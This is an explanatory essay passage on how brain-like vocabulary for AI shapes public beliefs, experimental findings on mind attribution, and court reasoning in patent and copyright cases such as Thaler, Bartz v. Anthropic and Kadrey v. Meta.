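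People's comments suggest they were mostly judging what the products did. Several chose the product that would do less damage if it failed, such as a truck that carries goods rather than a bus that carries people. *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (Inie, 2024) analysed almost 3,000 such comments on the same products and found that the descriptions did influence some respondents.

Replacing every brain-related word with plain language to avoid a false impression may create a different one. One person trusted JurisDecide because it "doesn't use neural networks", although its "weighted networks" were neural networks. Another trusted an email program more than "any AI" because its description said "automatic pattern matching".

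The experiment changed several words at once, and it measured trust rather than whether people believed that a machine works like a brain. No published experiment seems to have changed only the word "neural" or tested whether brain wording makes people expect more of future machines. This is surprising, since critics often blame the vocabulary.

### When the message changes too

Beliefs about machine minds can shift quickly when people hear a different description of the machine. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed three groups of people videos, each under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, respectively. A fourth group watched no video. All 470 participants then rated the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities,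 such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

People who had watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. The machine and tool videos didn't change these ratings. The result held in a second study with 604 people nine months later. In that study, the machine video also made people less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers.

This is consistent with Hou and colleagues' result, because their two versions made the same claims in different words, whereas the companion video made a claim of its own, that a language model can be a social partner with intentions. Chen and colleagues also asked directly about minds right after the video, so some people may have repeated what they had just heard. Taken together, the experiments suggest that writing "the model thinks" in passing has little effect on people's beliefs, but that a company selling its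 model as a friend may have more. "The brain is a computer, so AI will soon do everything you can" also makes a claim of its own, and nobody has tested its effect in this way.

### One article among thousands

An experiment that tests a single reading can't rule out effects that build up slowly. If each article with human-like wording moved a reader's opinion by a hundredth of a point on a five-point scale, an experiment with 815 people wouldn't detect it. Fifty such articles a year could together move the reader's opinion by half a point, though the effect of each might equally fade before the next arrived.

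The people in the plain-wording groups had also been exposed to human-like wording for years. About 89 percent of Hou and colleagues' participants had used a chatbot, and many must have heard of "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" before the experiment. The comparison therefore measured only the effect of reading eight more pages of such language. To measure the effect of long exposure, researchers would have to change what people read for months, for example by randomly assigning them to differently worded news feeds. Until then, the claim that brain language has gradually misled the public remains possible but unproven.

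### Explaining AI to lawyers

Judges and lawyers have to apply old laws to machines that most of them can't analyse mathematically, so they might rely on the comparison with the brain more than the average newspaper reader does. Tomas Fitzgerald, an Australian legal scholar, described in The Conversation in 2022 how he had examined every use of "neural network" in a set of Australian law journals from 2015 to 2021, in nearly 50 papers. Two-thirds of the explanations he found referred to the mind or to biological neurons, and most of those said the systems replicate what human minds or brains do. Only three papers discussed the mathematics beyond a general mention of statistics, and none included a formula.

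These papers were by law academics, so they show what lawyers might read rather than how courts decide. Some official explanations are more careful. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *What is artificial intelligence?* describes deep learning as "loosely based" on how the brain processes information. *AI and the Courts in 2025*, a judge's speech on the Federal Court of Australia's website, calls a neural network a method "inspired by the human brain". Both descriptions are mainly about where the idea came from. They are fair as history, but they don't help a lawyer understand what the network does.

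Fitzgerald gives *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* as an example of the comparison affecting a ruling. Stephen Thaler had applied for a patent that named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor, and in 2021 Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court of Australia allowed this. Fitzgerald picks out two of Beach's reasons. Beach read "inventor" as a word for whatever performs a function, like "dishwasher", which can mean a person or a machine. He also reasoned, by comparison with human neurons, that DABUS could count as autonomous.

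The comparison gave some support to the second step, but it was a poor argument for it. A chess program chooses moves that nobody chose for it, whether or not it contains anything like a neuron. A court would need to know what Thaler did and what the machine did to decide whether DABUS had invented something by itself. Five judges overturned the decision in 2022 because they read Australian patent law as requiring a human inventor, which would exclude even a perfect electronic copy of a brain.

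### Does a model learn from books as people do?

A more important version of the argument comes up in copyright disputes. People learn to write by reading other people's books, and they don't owe the authors anything for what they learn. AI companies and their supporters say that training a model is also learning, so it shouldn't require permission.

The argument depends on the law treating the two kinds of learning alike, whether or not artificial units resemble neurons. But copyright law restricts copying, not learning. A person can read a borrowed book without copying it, while a company has to copy a book to train a model on it. In the United States, some copying is legal as "fair use", which judges decide by weighing four factors. The arguments about AI have mostly concerned the purpose of the copying, which favours fair use if it is "transformative", and the harm to the market for the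 original.

In a May 2025 report, the US Copyright Office rejected the comparison as a reason to treat all AI training as transformative. It said that a student can't copy all the books in a library just because the purpose is to learn. It added that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, while training uses perfect copies and produces a model that can write at superhuman speed and scale. The Office still expected some training to be fair use on other grounds, and its report doesn't bind the courts.

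Judge William Alsup relied heavily on the comparison in his ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* on 23 June 2025. Three authors had sued Anthropic for training its Claude models on their books. Alsup compared the models to a reader who wants to become a writer and called the training "exceedingly transformative". He also had other grounds for ruling that the training was fair use, including that the authors didn't claim Claude had given users copies of their books.

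The comparison mattered most when Alsup considered the market for books. The authors who sued feared that Claude would flood it with competing works. Alsup replied that they might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also leads to more competing books.

The comparison with human readers didn't help Anthropic defend downloading more than seven million pirated books for a permanent library, because people aren't allowed to pirate books either. Alsup sent that part of the case to trial. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each book covered.

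Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, a similar case brought by 13 authors, and called the schoolchildren comparison "inapt". He said that teaching children to write is not remotely like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with very little time or creativity. He thought Alsup had used the comparison to dismiss the most important of the four factors. This seems right to me. Whether machine-written novels will reduce the sales of human ones depends on how many there are and who buys them, not on how the machine learned to write.

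Chhabria still ruled for Meta, because the authors had offered no meaningful evidence that its models had harmed their sales. He also used the difference between people and machines in Meta's favour. A language model processes a book by predicting its words and adjusting its weights, which isn't how people read, so Meta's purpose in copying the books was unlike a reader's. Both judges found that the training in their cases was fair use, although one accepted the comparison and the other rejected it.

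European courts soon faced the more technical question of whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, on 4 November 2025, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights don't store the photographs it was trained on. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith wrote that the model had "learnt" patterns, but she based her decision on whether it stored copies, not on any likeness to a human learner.

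A week later, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case about the lyrics of nine German songs. OpenAI had argued that its models don't store particular texts and only reflect what they have learned from all their training data. The court found that the models reproduced the lyrics largely word for word when given simple prompts, and concluded that their weights contained copies. Treating the models as human learners would have helped OpenAI, because people don't infringe copyright by remembering a song.
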